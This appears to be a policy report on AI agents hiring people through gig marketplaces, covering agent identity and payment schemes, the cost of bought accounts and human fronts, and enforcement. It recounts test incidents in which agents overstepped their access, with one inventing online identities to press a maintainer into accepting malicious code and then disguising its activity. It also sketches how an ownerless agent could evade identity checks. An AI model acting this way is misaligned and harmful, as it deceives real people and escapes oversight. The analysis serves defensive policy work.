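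They also propose an agent ID, a unique identifier for each running copy of an agent. It could help investigate the kind of crime Krook describes, in which an agent splits a plan into errands that each look harmless. If one agent had ordered all the errands through several helper agents, the IDs could link the helpers to that agent. But investigators would need every marketplace involved to record the IDs, and a careful criminal would avoid using the same agent twice.

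An ID could also carry certificates about the agent, such as a statement that a person regularly reviews its actions. Chan and colleagues warn that certificates can mislead. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often did no checks, and one study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. This may be because companies with something to hide had the most to gain from a certificate.

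Chan and colleagues expect online platforms to drive adoption, because customers will want to know that a person is responsible for the service they are buying. By that argument, a gig marketplace has more reason to ask for credentials from agents that work for people than from agents that hire people, since the agents that hire are the customers.

### Schemes from the payment companies

Google, Visa and Mastercard have each published a way for agents to prove that they are authorized to spend someone's money. The schemes are designed for shopping, but they could also cover hiring someone for an errand if the marketplace acted as the merchant.

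#### Google's AP2

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Under AP2, an agent shows a "mandate", a signed record of what its user has approved. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the user can either approve a specific purchase or set conditions that the agent must meet when it buys something later.

In the second case, our principal would sign a mandate with her conditions. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits she could set, including a total budget, a range for each payment, and which businesses the agent may pay. The marketplace would sign an offer of one photograph for $118, and the agent would accept it with its own key. The marketplace would check that the offer met her conditions, and the company supplying the payment details would separately check the amount. If the marketplace was unsure what she wanted, it could ask her to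 confirm.

AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker, so an AI must not run the screen where the principal approves the mandate. The protocol also forbids agents to use one mandate for several purchases at once. A misbehaving agent might ignore that rule, so a marketplace or payment company would have to enforce it.

AP2 also helps connect what the marketplace knows about the work with what the bank knows about the cardholder. The marketplace receives a record of the job, the payment companies receive a record of the payment, and a shared fingerprint links the two. Investigators could combine these records in a dispute, but AP2 leaves others to decide how long companies must keep them.

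Either the user or the company that provides the agent can sign a mandate. If the provider is on a list of companies the marketplace trusts, its key can sign for the user. The marketplace then relies on the provider to have obtained the user's consent.

#### Visa and Mastercard

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is meant to help shops tell agents that Visa has approved from malicious bots. Visa vets each agent and gives it a unique signing key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The agent signs its requests to a shop, and the shop checks the signature with the agent's public key, according to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*. Visa says the agent also sends information that helps the shop recognise the customer.

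Mastercard says its Agent Pay requires agents to be registered and verified. Its newer scheme, Verifiable Intent, concentrates on the cardholder. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, describes a record that confirms which cardholder authorised the agent, what they told it to do and what it bought. The cardholder confirms the instructions with a biometric step, such as a fingerprint or face scan, before the agent can buy anything.

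Verifiable Intent shows each company only the details it needs. A marketplace might therefore have proof that a cardholder approved the errand without getting full details of their identity or other requests.

None of these schemes is a finished standard. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* is a version 0.1 draft, and in March 2026 the company still planned to build it into Agent Pay. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops replacements for passwords, announced in April that Google and Mastercard had contributed their schemes as starting points for shared standards. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments group, so the schemes may eventually converge.

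The schemes don't require a marketplace to ask who is hiring, and it can still accept an ordinary card payment without any of these records. They give it evidence to use in a dispute, which may be enough to persuade a shop worried about refunds to adopt them.

### "Know your agent" and other schemes

Companies that sell identity checks have started to offer "know your agent" (KYA) products. The name copies know-your-customer, but it covers several different checks.

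In January 2026, the verification company Sumsub launched an AI agent verification tool that links automated activity to a verified human. The system detects automation, estimates the risk and adds checks only when needed, according to PYMNTS's *Sumsub Adds AI Agent Verification to Know Your Agent Framework*. In high-risk cases it can require a liveness test, which checks that a real person, not a deepfake, is present. This description comes from Sumsub's press release and doesn't show how often the system detects agents.

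KYAPay, a protocol discussed in the OpenID Foundation's paper, combines verified identity details and payment information in one file, so that an agent can sign up for a service and pay in a single step. For an agent that wants to hire someone on a new marketplace, this would replace the sign-up form and the saved card.

Web Bot Auth is a narrower proposal. The company that runs an agent signs the agent's requests to websites, which shows each website where they came from. The signature doesn't identify the user the agent is working for. Cloudflare, which protects many websites from attacks, is one of the proposal's supporters.

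OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, labels agent accounts without checking identity. According to OpenSea's *Agent accounts*, any account holder can mark their account as an agent. Another account can be shown as the agent's owner only if both sides agree, so an agent can't claim a famous owner without their consent. OpenSea doesn't check that the agent is software or that the owner runs it. Either side can end the relationship at any time, and OpenSea then deletes it without keeping a public history.

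The US government has only begun work on agent identity. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper that covers, among other topics, how to identify agents, what they should be allowed to do, and how to prove afterwards what they did. Otsuka and colleagues consider its direction sound but say it lacks instructions a company could follow. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also started an initiative on agent standards that month.

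| Scheme | What a successful check shows | Who vouches for it | Must a person stand behind the agent? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues' proposal | A user gave this agent this permission | An identity provider and the user | Yes, but perhaps only as an email account | Research proposal |
| AP2 (Google) | Someone approved purchases within these limits | The user or a trusted agent provider | Yes, to approve the limits | Version 0.2, under development at FIDO |
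| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa approved this agent | Visa | Someone has to enrol it | Open to merchants and developers |
| Verifiable Intent | A cardholder gave the agent these instructions | The cardholder, after a biometric step | Yes | Draft, version 0.1 |
| Sumsub's KYA product | A verified person is behind the automation | Sumsub | Yes | On sale |
| Web Bot Auth | A known company runs the agent | That company | No particular user | Proposed internet standard |
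| OpenSea's agent accounts | Two accounts agree that one owns the other | The two accounts | No | In use on OpenSea |

Identity schemes for agents are on sale, but adoption appears limited. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as having identities of their own, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. When several agents share a key, a log may not show which one made a request. A marketplace will find it even harder to identify agents that their own companies can't tell apart.

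### Could an ownerless agent get a credential?

An agent with no owner would have trouble with any scheme that requires a person's approval. Under AP2 or Verifiable Intent, it would have no cardholder to sign its instructions. If Sumsub asked for a liveness test, it would have no face to present. It would need a person to act as its front, as it would to open a bank account.

These schemes could also stop an agent whose owner has died or forgotten about it, because a mandate can have an end date. AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task. In our example, the agent would have to stop hiring after a week unless the principal signed again.

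Schemes that identify only the software give less protection. If an agent escaped its developer's control but kept a key from an approved product, its signature would remain valid until somebody noticed and withdrew the key. Web Bot Auth could have the same problem. An ownerless agent doesn't need to deceive anyone on OpenSea, which treats an empty owner field as "the ordinary case".

An agent could also sign its own claims. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which helps agents from different companies work together, lets an agent publish a card with its name and skills. Otsuka and colleagues note that no outsider has to confirm what is on the card. A marketplace that wanted to keep out ownerless agents would therefore have to choose which issuers to trust, and one careless issuer among them would be enough to let such an agent in.

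### Agents that pose as humans

An agent that can't get a credential may not need one, because Upwork and Taskrabbit accept human clients, who don't have agent credentials. The agent can sign up as a human without disclosing that it is software.

The comparison with licence plates fails here because police can see that a car has no plate, but a marketplace can't always tell that a requester is software. When an agent operates a web browser, its actions are nearly impossible to distinguish from its user's, according to the OpenID Foundation's paper.

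Chan and colleagues think that a service could require IDs if it dealt only with agents, or if agents had to use a separate entrance. They think this would be harder for services that also handle other traffic. RentAHuman could require a credential for jobs posted through its software channels, but an agent that was refused could post through the web page that people use.

A marketplace could instead make credentials attractive, for example by letting agents that have them post more jobs or use a faster interface. Chan and colleagues suggest doing this soon, while agents still struggle with websites made for people. Honest companies would probably use credentials, because a reliable connection saves them work. But an agent that had a reason to hide and needed only one task done, such as taking a photograph, would gain nothing from being allowed to post more jobs.

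### Asking humans for proof

A marketplace could close this gap by requiring every requester to prove that they are human or that a verified person is responsible for them. South and colleagues similarly suggest that online spaces meant for people could admit agents linked to verified users.

One form of proof is a personhood credential, which shows that its holder is a real and distinct human without showing which one. An issuer first checks that the applicant is a person and doesn't already have a credential from the same issuer. The credential is then stored on the person's phone or computer. When the person uses it on a website, the device produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that they hold a valid credential and reveals nothing else.

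A well-designed credential also lets a website recognise a returning person without letting two websites link their records of that person. A marketplace could then allow each person one requester account and permanently ban someone without knowing their name. This would make it harder to run hundreds of fake accounts. An investigator couldn't use the credential to identify who ordered a particular errand unless the issuer or another intermediary kept a way to do so.

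A digital identity wallet can reveal more. It is an app that holds signed documents, such as an electronic version of a national identity card. The EU's eIDAS 2.0 regulation requires a wallet system that works across the union. The system is built for citizens, but Otsuka and colleagues think its technology could extend to authorising agents. In our example, the principal could use her wallet in the first step, to prove who she is, and perhaps again to sign the $200 permission.

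A wallet holder can choose which details to share. A marketplace might ask for a full name, or only for proof that the requester is an adult. A name would help an investigator more, but the marketplace would then hold more of everyone's personal details.

Either kind of proof would be a large change for marketplaces that now let clients start with an email address and a card. It would also have to apply to everyone, because if people could skip it by ticking a box, agents could too.

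### Lending and selling a credential

A credential, like a KYC check, shows that an issuer once checked a real person, but not that the same person is using it now. A fingerprint lock on the phone protects against thieves but does little when the owner is willing to unlock the phone for someone else.

Agent permissions make it even easier for people to lend their identities, because these permissions are designed to let software act on a person's authority. Suppose a human front signs a permission for an agent that somebody else controls, or that nobody controls. The marketplace accepts the agent because the front's name is real, the signature is genuine and the spending limit is in order. An honest principal's file would look the same, because a signature doesn't show who decides what the agent does.

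People may be more willing to lend a personhood credential than a bank account, because the bank has their name on file. The credential hides the holder's name from the website, which protects honest users but also makes the credential safer to lend.

If each person can have only one credential, a marketplace that bans someone using a borrowed credential also shuts out its owner. That might deter owners who regularly hire people through the site from lending their credentials, but not owners who never use it. The limit also forces a buyer who wants 1,000 accounts to find 1,000 sellers, though an agent that needs one account has to find only one.

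A front who doesn't understand what they are signing might be easier to protect. AP2 requires that users see the mandate on an ordinary, non-AI screen and give informed consent there. Someone who thinks they are filling in a form for a new job might stop if the screen says that an unfamiliar agent will be able to spend $200 in their name. South and colleagues warn that people who see too many permission requests start granting them without reading, so the wording would have to be clear.

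Repeating the check hinders a willing front more than strengthening it does. If the marketplace asked for a liveness test only once, the front could pass it and hand over the account. If it asked before every hire, the front would have to be available each time. They could still do that, but they could serve fewer buyers and would probably charge more.

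## How cheaply can the checks be passed, alone or through a human front?

An AI agent can get past a phone check for a few cents or dollars, because a large market sells phone verification for new accounts. There is little evidence that an agent can pass a document and face check by itself, but a human front can. In February 2026, a requester on RentAHuman offered $150 for a financial account that had already passed its checks. Two US criminal cases show that people kept hundreds of stolen or borrowed identities in use for years.

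### What AI models have done by themselves

RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers the skills an AI model would need to copy itself across the internet. The model would have to rent computers, which requires money and accounts, so some of the tasks are to pass the know-your-customer (KYC) checks that guard financial services and to buy computing power from a cloud provider.

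Models have improved quickly on these tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

AISI doesn't score identity checks separately. If one of the 11 tasks were an identity check, a model could fail it every time and still score 60% overall by averaging 66% on the other ten. The models did best at the early stages, getting money and computing power, where an identity check would come. They did worse at copying themselves to a new machine and keeping access to it.

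The tasks are also simplified versions of real ones, and AISI warns that success on them doesn't guarantee success outside the test. This matters a lot for identity checks, because a real bank can compare an applicant with outside records and change its procedure after a fraud. As of 25 November 2026, AISI had announced no newer results on self-replication or identity checks on its blog. Later models would probably score higher, but the published figures don't show how much of the gain would come from the KYC tasks.

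Models have also run into checks on the real internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model taking a security test gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In one, a model called Mythos 5 tried to open an account on a public software site and was asked for a phone number. It tried to get money to buy a number and failed, but found a way to register without one, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, called the steps "comically convoluted". Anthropic says the model wrongly believed that everything it could reach was part of the exercise.

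The phone check stopped Mythos 5 only until the model found a company that didn't ask for a number. Marketplaces have the same weakness. If Upwork asked every new client for a passport, an agent without one could go to RentAHuman. Mythos 5 was also short of money, and an agent with a few dollars might have bought a number.

In a second incident that month, AISI discovered on 28 July 2026 that agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent made up several online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

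Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. However, AISI had given it open internet access and switched off some of the developer's safeguards, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI can't yet say how far the agent understood that the people were real.

The invented identities didn't have to pass a passport check, because code-sharing sites don't normally ask for one. The reviewer stopped the attack by recognising bad code and didn't need to know who had sent it. In the same incident, one agent left accounts and instructions behind, and other agents working on the same challenge found and used them. If agents that hire people did the same, one successful sign-up could serve many of them until the marketplace noticed.

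An agent can fill in forms, write convincing messages and keep up an invented name, at least for a while. That may be enough to open a requester's account on a marketplace that asks only for contact details, but it isn't enough to open a bank account.

### What accounts and identities cost

Many sites text new users a code to confirm that they have a working phone number. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index of what it costs to buy this confirmation in every country on more than 500 sites, including social networks, cryptocurrency exchanges, Airbnb and Uber. The researchers identified 17 sellers and concentrated on the ten with the most traffic. They calculate prices from four of them at any one time.

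Between July 2024 and July 2025, the average price of a fake account was 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in the UK, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. The researchers attribute the higher prices in Australia and Japan to the cost of SIM cards and rules about photo ID. At these prices, 1,000 fake accounts would cost about $260 in the United States and $4,930 in Japan, but an agent that needed one account to order a $118 errand would pay less than $5 in either country.

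Some purchases fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big seller and over 90% of the time with another. At the average price of 26 cents per attempt, a working account would cost about $1.24 with the first seller and under 29 cents with the second. These figures are rough because either seller may charge more or less than the average, but a phone check is very cheap to pass even with the worse seller.

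Strict rules in one country may do little about an account that works everywhere. A fake Facebook account registered in Russia can post about American elections, says Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study. The country matters more for WhatsApp and Telegram accounts because they are tied to visible phone numbers, and prices are higher, averaging $1.02 for WhatsApp and 89 cents for Telegram. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, sellers had suspended registrations with Russian numbers by September 2025 but still sold numbers from other countries. The UK banned SIM farms, which hold thousands of SIM cards for registering accounts, in April 2025, too late for the study to measure the effect.

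A text message isn't enough on a site that requires a document or a face, so a buyer there needs an account that a real person has opened. Mehta and Deshkumar describe the $150 offer on RentAHuman, which promised payment in cryptocurrency, as textbook money-mule recruitment. The account would let its buyer receive and send money under the worker's name.

| What the buyer gets | Price | Date | Source |
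|---|---|---|---|
| Phone confirmation for one account, UK | $0.10 on average | July 2024 to July 2025 | University of Cambridge |
| Phone confirmation for one account, US | $0.26 on average | July 2024 to July 2025 | University of Cambridge |
| Phone confirmation for one account, Japan | $4.93 on average | July 2024 to July 2025 | University of Cambridge |
| A person's sign-up with a financial or crypto platform, including its KYC check | $3 to $5 offered | February 2026 | Mehta and Deshkumar |
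| A new email account | $12 to $15 offered | February 2026 | Mehta and Deshkumar |
| A verified financial account | $150 offered | February 2026 | Mehta and Deshkumar |
| A person to pose as someone else in interviews and meetings | $60 an hour offered, about $1,800 in total | February 2026 | Mehta and Deshkumar |

The Cambridge figures are sellers' prices in a working market, while the RentAHuman figures are buyers' offers, and few of those buyers seem to have hired anyone. Mehta and Deshkumar count 295 filled places out of 12,049 across the whole site, or 2.4%, but elsewhere report a fill rate of 0.8%.

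Workers were interested, though. Two postings for new email accounts, both from the same requester, attracted 87 and 8 applications, and a posting for help with login codes attracted 79. Applying was free, and some workers would probably have dropped out once they learned what the job involved. Still, a buyer may be able to offer less than $150, since 35 people applied to the $150 posting and the requester needed only the cheapest of them.

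A verified account probably costs much more than a KYC sign-up ($150 versus $3 to $5) because the buyer takes control of the account. A person who signs up through a referral link keeps control and can close the account later, while a person who sells an account lets a stranger use their name and may be held responsible for what the stranger does.

People were trading accounts long before agents could hire anyone, so an agent looking to buy one would be joining an existing market. Mehta and Deshkumar cite research on sellers of phone-verified Twitter accounts, who registered 10% to 20% of all the accounts that Twitter later flagged as spam and earned between $127,000 and $459,000 in ten months.

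### The North Korean remote-worker cases

The best evidence of how well bought identities work comes from US prosecutions. North Korea has sent thousands of skilled IT workers around the world to get remote jobs under false, stolen or borrowed American identities, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). US officials say the wages help pay for the country's weapons programmes.

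Although these workers were looking for work rather than hiring, their cases are relevant to AI requesters. Freelance marketplaces mostly check workers more closely than requesters, so an identity good enough to get work on a marketplace would probably be good enough to post a job there.

Oleksandr Didenko of Kyiv ran a website that helped overseas IT workers buy or rent identities. From 2021 his customers used these identities to get hired on freelance platforms based in California and Pennsylvania, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. The news site CyberScoop reports that he created more than 2,500 fraudulent accounts on freelance, money-transfer, email and social media sites, or about three for each identity he managed.

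US companies sent laptops for their new employees to Christina Chapman's home in Litchfield Park, Arizona, and she kept them running there so that the employees appeared to be working in the United States. She shipped another 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. When agents searched her home in October 2023, they seized more than 90 laptops, each of which she had labelled with the associated company and identity.

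| | Didenko | Chapman |
|---|---|---|
| Identities | As many as 871 | 68 |
| US companies deceived | 40 | 309 |
| Money the scheme brought in | Hundreds of thousands of dollars in wages | More than $17 million |
| Money the defendant must give up or pay | Forfeiture of more than $1.4 million, and $46,547 in restitution | Forfeiture of $284,556, and a judgment of $176,850 |
| Prison sentence | 60 months (February 2026) | 102 months (July 2025) |

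The schemes divided the work of a front among several people. Most of the names belonged to Americans whose identities had been stolen, so they weren't fronts. Other people received the computers, including some in Virginia, Tennessee and California whom Didenko paid. He also gave his customers access to the US financial system through money transmitters, which have lighter duties than banks, so that customers didn't have to open an account in person at a US bank.

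Chapman hosted laptops for the workers and also acted as a money mule, receiving their wages in her own bank accounts and transferring money abroad.

Fortune (2025) reports $17.1 million in salaries in Chapman's case, which works out to an average of about $251,000 per identity, from four or five employers paying about $55,000 each. Some identities probably earned much more than others, but a $150 account would be a trivial expense even for one that earned a small fraction of that average.

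The figures for Didenko are harder to use. The Justice Department says his customers earned hundreds of thousands of dollars, yet he agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million. Perhaps the wage figure covers only part of the scheme, or the forfeiture covers more than his fees. Dividing $1.4 million by 871 identities gives about $1,600 each, but that isn't the price of an identity, because he also sold accounts and computer hosting.

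In some ways, the market worked like an ordinary service business. In autumn 2023, a customer unhappy with Didenko's laptop farm in Virginia told him to send the computer to Chapman's instead, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian Pleads Guilty in DC in Laptop Farm Scheme*. Agents searched Chapman's home that October.

Didenko's customers used his identities for about three years before the government seized his website in May 2024. The workers also tried to get jobs at two US agencies. The IRS says these attempts were "generally unsuccessful" but doesn't explain why. Stricter vetting is one possible reason, but two agencies are too few to judge how well it works.

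### What a bought account adds to the cost of hiring

A simple model can show when checks make hiring expensive. Suppose an agent pays workers from an account that it bought, and the bank eventually notices and closes it. The cost of evasion for each dollar of wages is:

(price of the account + money lost when it closes) / wages paid before it closes

If the bank closes an account that cost $150 after it has paid workers $2,000, and the $300 still in it is lost, evasion costs $450, or 22.5 cents per dollar of wages. If the account lasts long enough to pay out $20,000, the cost falls to 2.25 cents. The $300 and the wage figures are only illustrations.

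The table adds a check at opening so strict that an account costs ten times as much.

| Wages paid before the bank closes the account | Cost per dollar, account bought for $150 | Cost per dollar, account bought for $1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 (one errand) | $4.50 | $18.00 |
| $2,000 (20 errands) | 22.5 cents | 90 cents |
| $20,000 (200 errands) | 2.25 cents | 9 cents |
| $250,000 (about the average for one identity in Chapman's case) | 0.2 cents | 0.7 cents |

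A bank can raise the cost of evasion more effectively by catching accounts sooner than by making them harder to open. Catching an account after $2,000 instead of $20,000 makes evasion ten times as expensive. To match that through the check at opening alone, the bank would have to raise the price 28-fold, from $150 to $4,200.

A $450 loss equals RentAHuman's 18% fee on $2,500 in wages. An account that pays out more than $2,500 before it is lost costs the agent less than the marketplace would, and many businesses would pay 18% for convenience.

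If the bank froze $3,000 instead of $300, evasion would also cost more: 15.75 cents per dollar on $20,000 of wages, seven times as much. A marketplace that holds payments in escrow could have a similar effect by refusing to release money from suspicious accounts, but it would have to protect workers who had already done the job.

Sellers can also cheat. If only 21% of purchases produced a working account, as with the worse of the two sellers the Cambridge researchers tried, the expected price of a working account would rise from $150 to about $714. Evading the checks would then cost about 51 cents per dollar of wages on a total of $2,000, and 5 cents on $20,000. The 21% rate comes from phone checks on Facebook, and sellers of bank accounts might be more or less reliable.

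Chapman's case offers another comparison, though a weak one. The $176,850 judgment against her is about 1% of the salaries in the scheme. If she earned about that much, which the IRS doesn't say, the workers paid her about a cent per dollar of wages to host the laptops and move the money. That rate would fall between the $20,000 and $250,000 rows of the table.

#### When the model doesn't fit

The model assumes an agent that hires many people. For one errand, the cost per dollar looks very high, but the total is at most $450, and $150 if the bank never closes the account and the agent can use up the balance. That would discourage someone who wanted a photograph of a shop front, but not someone who needed a single worker for one step of a serious crime. In the case of the crime, closing the account the next day would also be too late, so a check before the first payment is more useful than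 quick detection afterwards.

An agent that already held stablecoins wouldn't need a bank account. It might have to buy only an email address or a phone number, and the $150 wouldn't apply.

An ownerless agent also has to get the $150 first, plus money to put in the account. Mythos 5 couldn't get enough money to buy a phone number during Anthropic's test, but it was trying to finish a security exercise and might do better if its task were to earn money. An agent with a principal could use the principal's money, but it could usually use the principal's accounts too, so it wouldn't need to buy one.

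### Could an AI manage a front?

The prices people charge or offer for a front don't show that an AI could find one, keep control of the account and avoid losing its money, all of which are harder than paying.

A front can steal from whoever bought the account, because it is in the front's name. They can withdraw the money or change the password, and the buyer can hardly complain to the bank. Escrow protects the buyer during the sale, because the marketplace can hold the payment until the seller hands over a working account, but it doesn't protect money the buyer puts in the account later. Criminals can limit theft by using people they know or by threatening them, but software has fewer ways to do either. It could send money in small amounts and stop if any went missing, which would limit its losses but take more work.

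Fronts also risk prison, and Chapman's sentence of eight and a half years ought to frighten anyone who is considering the same job and knows what it involves. But she was sentenced 21 months after the search of her home, and Didenko almost five years after his customers started using the identities he supplied. Someone who needs $150 this week may give little thought to a prison sentence several years away, and people who don't know they are fronts won't think about it at all.

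Chapman and Didenko both pleaded guilty. A front who cooperated after an arrest could give investigators messages, account names and wallet addresses, which might lead to the agent's principal if it had one. If nobody was behind the agent, investigators could close the accounts and ask a stablecoin issuer to freeze the tokens, but they would have no one else to arrest. The front would therefore probably take most of the blame.

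Organised people with government backing ran the North Korean schemes. The workers kept a collection of job postings at companies they wanted to work for. The Justice Department said the scheme "would be much more difficult to execute without individuals like [Didenko]", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. None of these cases shows software recruiting or supervising a human front.

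Didenko's case suggests that a buyer might not have to deal with theft, arrests and nervous fronts. He supplied identities, accounts and a place for the computers, so his customers could order a nearly complete service from one person. An agent that found a similar business would have to describe what it wanted, pay, and complain if the account stopped working, which current agents can probably do. The seller would handle the other problems and pass the cost on.

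It is unknown whether a seller like Didenko would accept an AI as a customer. Such sellers have little reason to check who their customers are, but they do have reason to worry about undercover police. A customer who never appears on camera might seem suspicious to them or might seem normal. Police can shut these businesses down, as they did with Didenko's, which probably raises prices for a time. Mehta and Deshkumar cite research which found that anonymous online markets reliably reappear after the police close them.

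The evidence about agents managing people directly is mixed. The agent in AISI's incident researched the maintainers of a software project, invented several people and, when challenged in public, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Recruiting a front would take some of the same skills. But the maintainer the agent was pressing refused, and the incident lasted four days at most, while a front who holds a bank account has to stay cooperative for weeks or months. In the RepliBench tests of 2025, the models were weak at keeping access over time, which is a different skill but requires similar persistence.

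An agent that hires openly can write to hundreds of people and needs only one to agree, so a low success rate with each person matters less than it did when one maintainer guarded one project. Marketplaces can spot this pattern, because a requester who asks many strangers to open accounts looks very different from one who wants a photograph.

Testers could measure this more directly. They could give an agent a budget, let it recruit from paid volunteers who had agreed to act as fronts, tell some of them to steal from the agent or report it, and count how much of the money had reached the workers after a month. They could also publish RepliBench's KYC results separately, which would show how often an agent needs a front.

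## Who would enforce the checks, and what would stricter ones cost?

Marketplaces and payment companies would do most of the enforcing, because they can close an account within days. Government agencies can impose heavier penalties, but they need a person or company to penalise, and their cases often take years. No authority appears to have acted against a marketplace where AI agents hire people. Stricter checks on requesters would make it harder for an ownerless agent to hire people, but they would also turn away some honest requesters and put more identity documents at risk of theft.

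### Who can act against whom

An AI agent with no owner can't pay a fine or go to prison, so enforcers have to work through the businesses and people it uses. The entries on speed are rough because speed depends on how soon someone notices a problem.

| Enforcer | Whom it can act against | Reach across borders | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | Requesters and workers on its site | Wherever its users are | Days |
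| Bank or card issuer | Its own customers | Wherever the customer uses the account | Fast, once it notices |
| Card network | Marketplaces that take its cards, through their banks | Most countries | Slower, because a bank has to act |
| Stablecoin issuer | Wallets holding its token, if it built in a way to freeze them | Any country | Fast, after police or a government names the wallet |
| Financial-crime agency | Banks, money transmitters and crypto exchanges | Mostly companies that do business in its country | Months or years |
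| Sanctions agency | Companies and people that deal with someone on its list | Mostly those under its own country's law | Fast for a new listing, slow for a penalty |
| Consumer or labour regulator | Companies that mislead the public; employers | Mostly its own country or state | Months or years |
| EU AI regulator | The agent's provider | Foreign providers too, if people in the EU use the system's output | Months or years |
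| Police and prosecutors | Requesters, human fronts and workers | Needs help from other countries | Years |

Even a marketplace's identity checks can come too late. Upwork gives clients seven days to answer a request for identity documents, and Fiverr gives 14. Our agent needs its photograph of a shop front this afternoon, so it could get the picture and abandon the account before either deadline. To stop the job, a marketplace would have to block hiring until the requester answered.

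Borders make this worse for governments. HCAMag's *AI's latest side hustle*, written from a Canadian perspective, warns that the client may be software built by an anonymous developer, running in another country and paying in cryptocurrency. Mehta and Deshkumar report that the February postings on RentAHuman covered 46 countries, most commonly the United States, Pakistan and Canada.

Suppose a worker in Pakistan does a job arranged through an American marketplace and paid for with a German card. Pakistani police can question the worker the same day, but the worker probably knows the least of anyone involved. To find the requester, the police would need the marketplace's records from the United States and then the cardholder's name from Germany.

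Some countries have extended their criminal law to cover what companies do abroad. Krook notes that the UK has done this for offences including fraud, bribery and money laundering, and expects it to do the same for AI. That would help against a foreign company with staff or money in the UK, but would do little about an anonymous developer without either.

### The record so far

In November 2026, two US states took action against AI developers, though neither action is a finding of guilt. California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Five days later, Claims Journal reported that Arizona had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over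 the apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI (*Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents*, 2026).

If an agent opened accounts in false names in the Arizona case, it would have had to pass identity checks, and the investigation could produce the best evidence so far of how well those checks work against AI. The case wouldn't bear on the checks if an agent broke into a bank's computers instead, because it wouldn't have had to pass one.

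States can bring cases like these without new AI laws. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) describes attorneys general using long-standing laws on consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising against AI products. They might use the same laws against a marketplace, for example by arguing that RentAHuman misled workers when it labelled nearly every requester "human".

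The authorities may not have had much to act on yet. Alexander Liteplo, RentAHuman's founder, said that the people who run or use AI agents usually post the jobs, according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas*. The article cites MIT researcher Iman YeckehZaare's analysis of 779 offers on the site. Requesters had labelled 676 of them as posted by humans, 72 as posted by agents or bots, and 31 as other, but nobody can verify these labels from public data. Four people offering their services on the site told the Spanish newspaper El País that no AI had ever hired them.

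Their complaints were about money. One of them, Gustavo Pérez Tempranillo, said he was never paid for some tasks and was paid for others only after he insisted. His account held three dollars. Another, a film-maker, applied to make a video for about $300 and heard nothing, so he never learned who would have hired him or had to pay him.

Sums this small rarely justify a lawsuit, but a regulator could combine many complaints into one case. A labour regulator would first have to decide whether the worker is an employee, and courts disagree about that even when the boss is a well-known company. JURIST reports that the UK Supreme Court gave Uber drivers the right to a minimum wage in 2021, while an appeals court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. JURIST argues that the more exactly software specifies a task, the stronger the case for treating the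 worker as an employee.

A ruling of that kind would affect identity checks indirectly. An employer has to keep records and pay what it owes, so someone with a legal name would have to take on the role. If courts assigned it to the marketplace whenever the requester couldn't be found, the marketplace would have a strong reason to identify its requesters.

### Who is liable for what an agent's workers do

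Marketplaces try to settle who is responsible in their terms. RentAHuman makes clients responsible for their agents, calls itself an intermediary, and leaves tax and insurance to the participants, according to Clubic. Taskrabbit's *Global Terms of Service* disclaim any liability from agreements between clients and workers, as well as responsibility for workers' compensation. Before Amazon Mechanical Turk closed, its *acceptable use policy* made account holders responsible for any script they used.

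These terms work reasonably well when an agent acts for a company that wants to keep its account. If the requester is known only by a username and a bought email address, an injured or unpaid worker has a valid claim but can't identify anyone to bring it against.

#### The gap in criminal law

Whether someone has committed a crime depends on the law, not on a platform's terms of service. For most crimes, a prosecutor has to show both an act and a state of mind, such as intent. An AI agent can't be guilty because the law doesn't treat it as a person, and the person or company it acts for may never have intended what it did. Krook considers who could be convicted in five situations, mainly under UK law.

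| Situation | Principal | Developer | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeds a legal instruction | No | No | Only if they knew |
| The principal orders a crime | Yes | Possibly, if negligent | Only if they knew |
| Nobody can identify the principal | No | Unlikely | Only if they knew |
| Several principals act together | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Only if they knew |
| Many agents direct one another | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Only if they knew |

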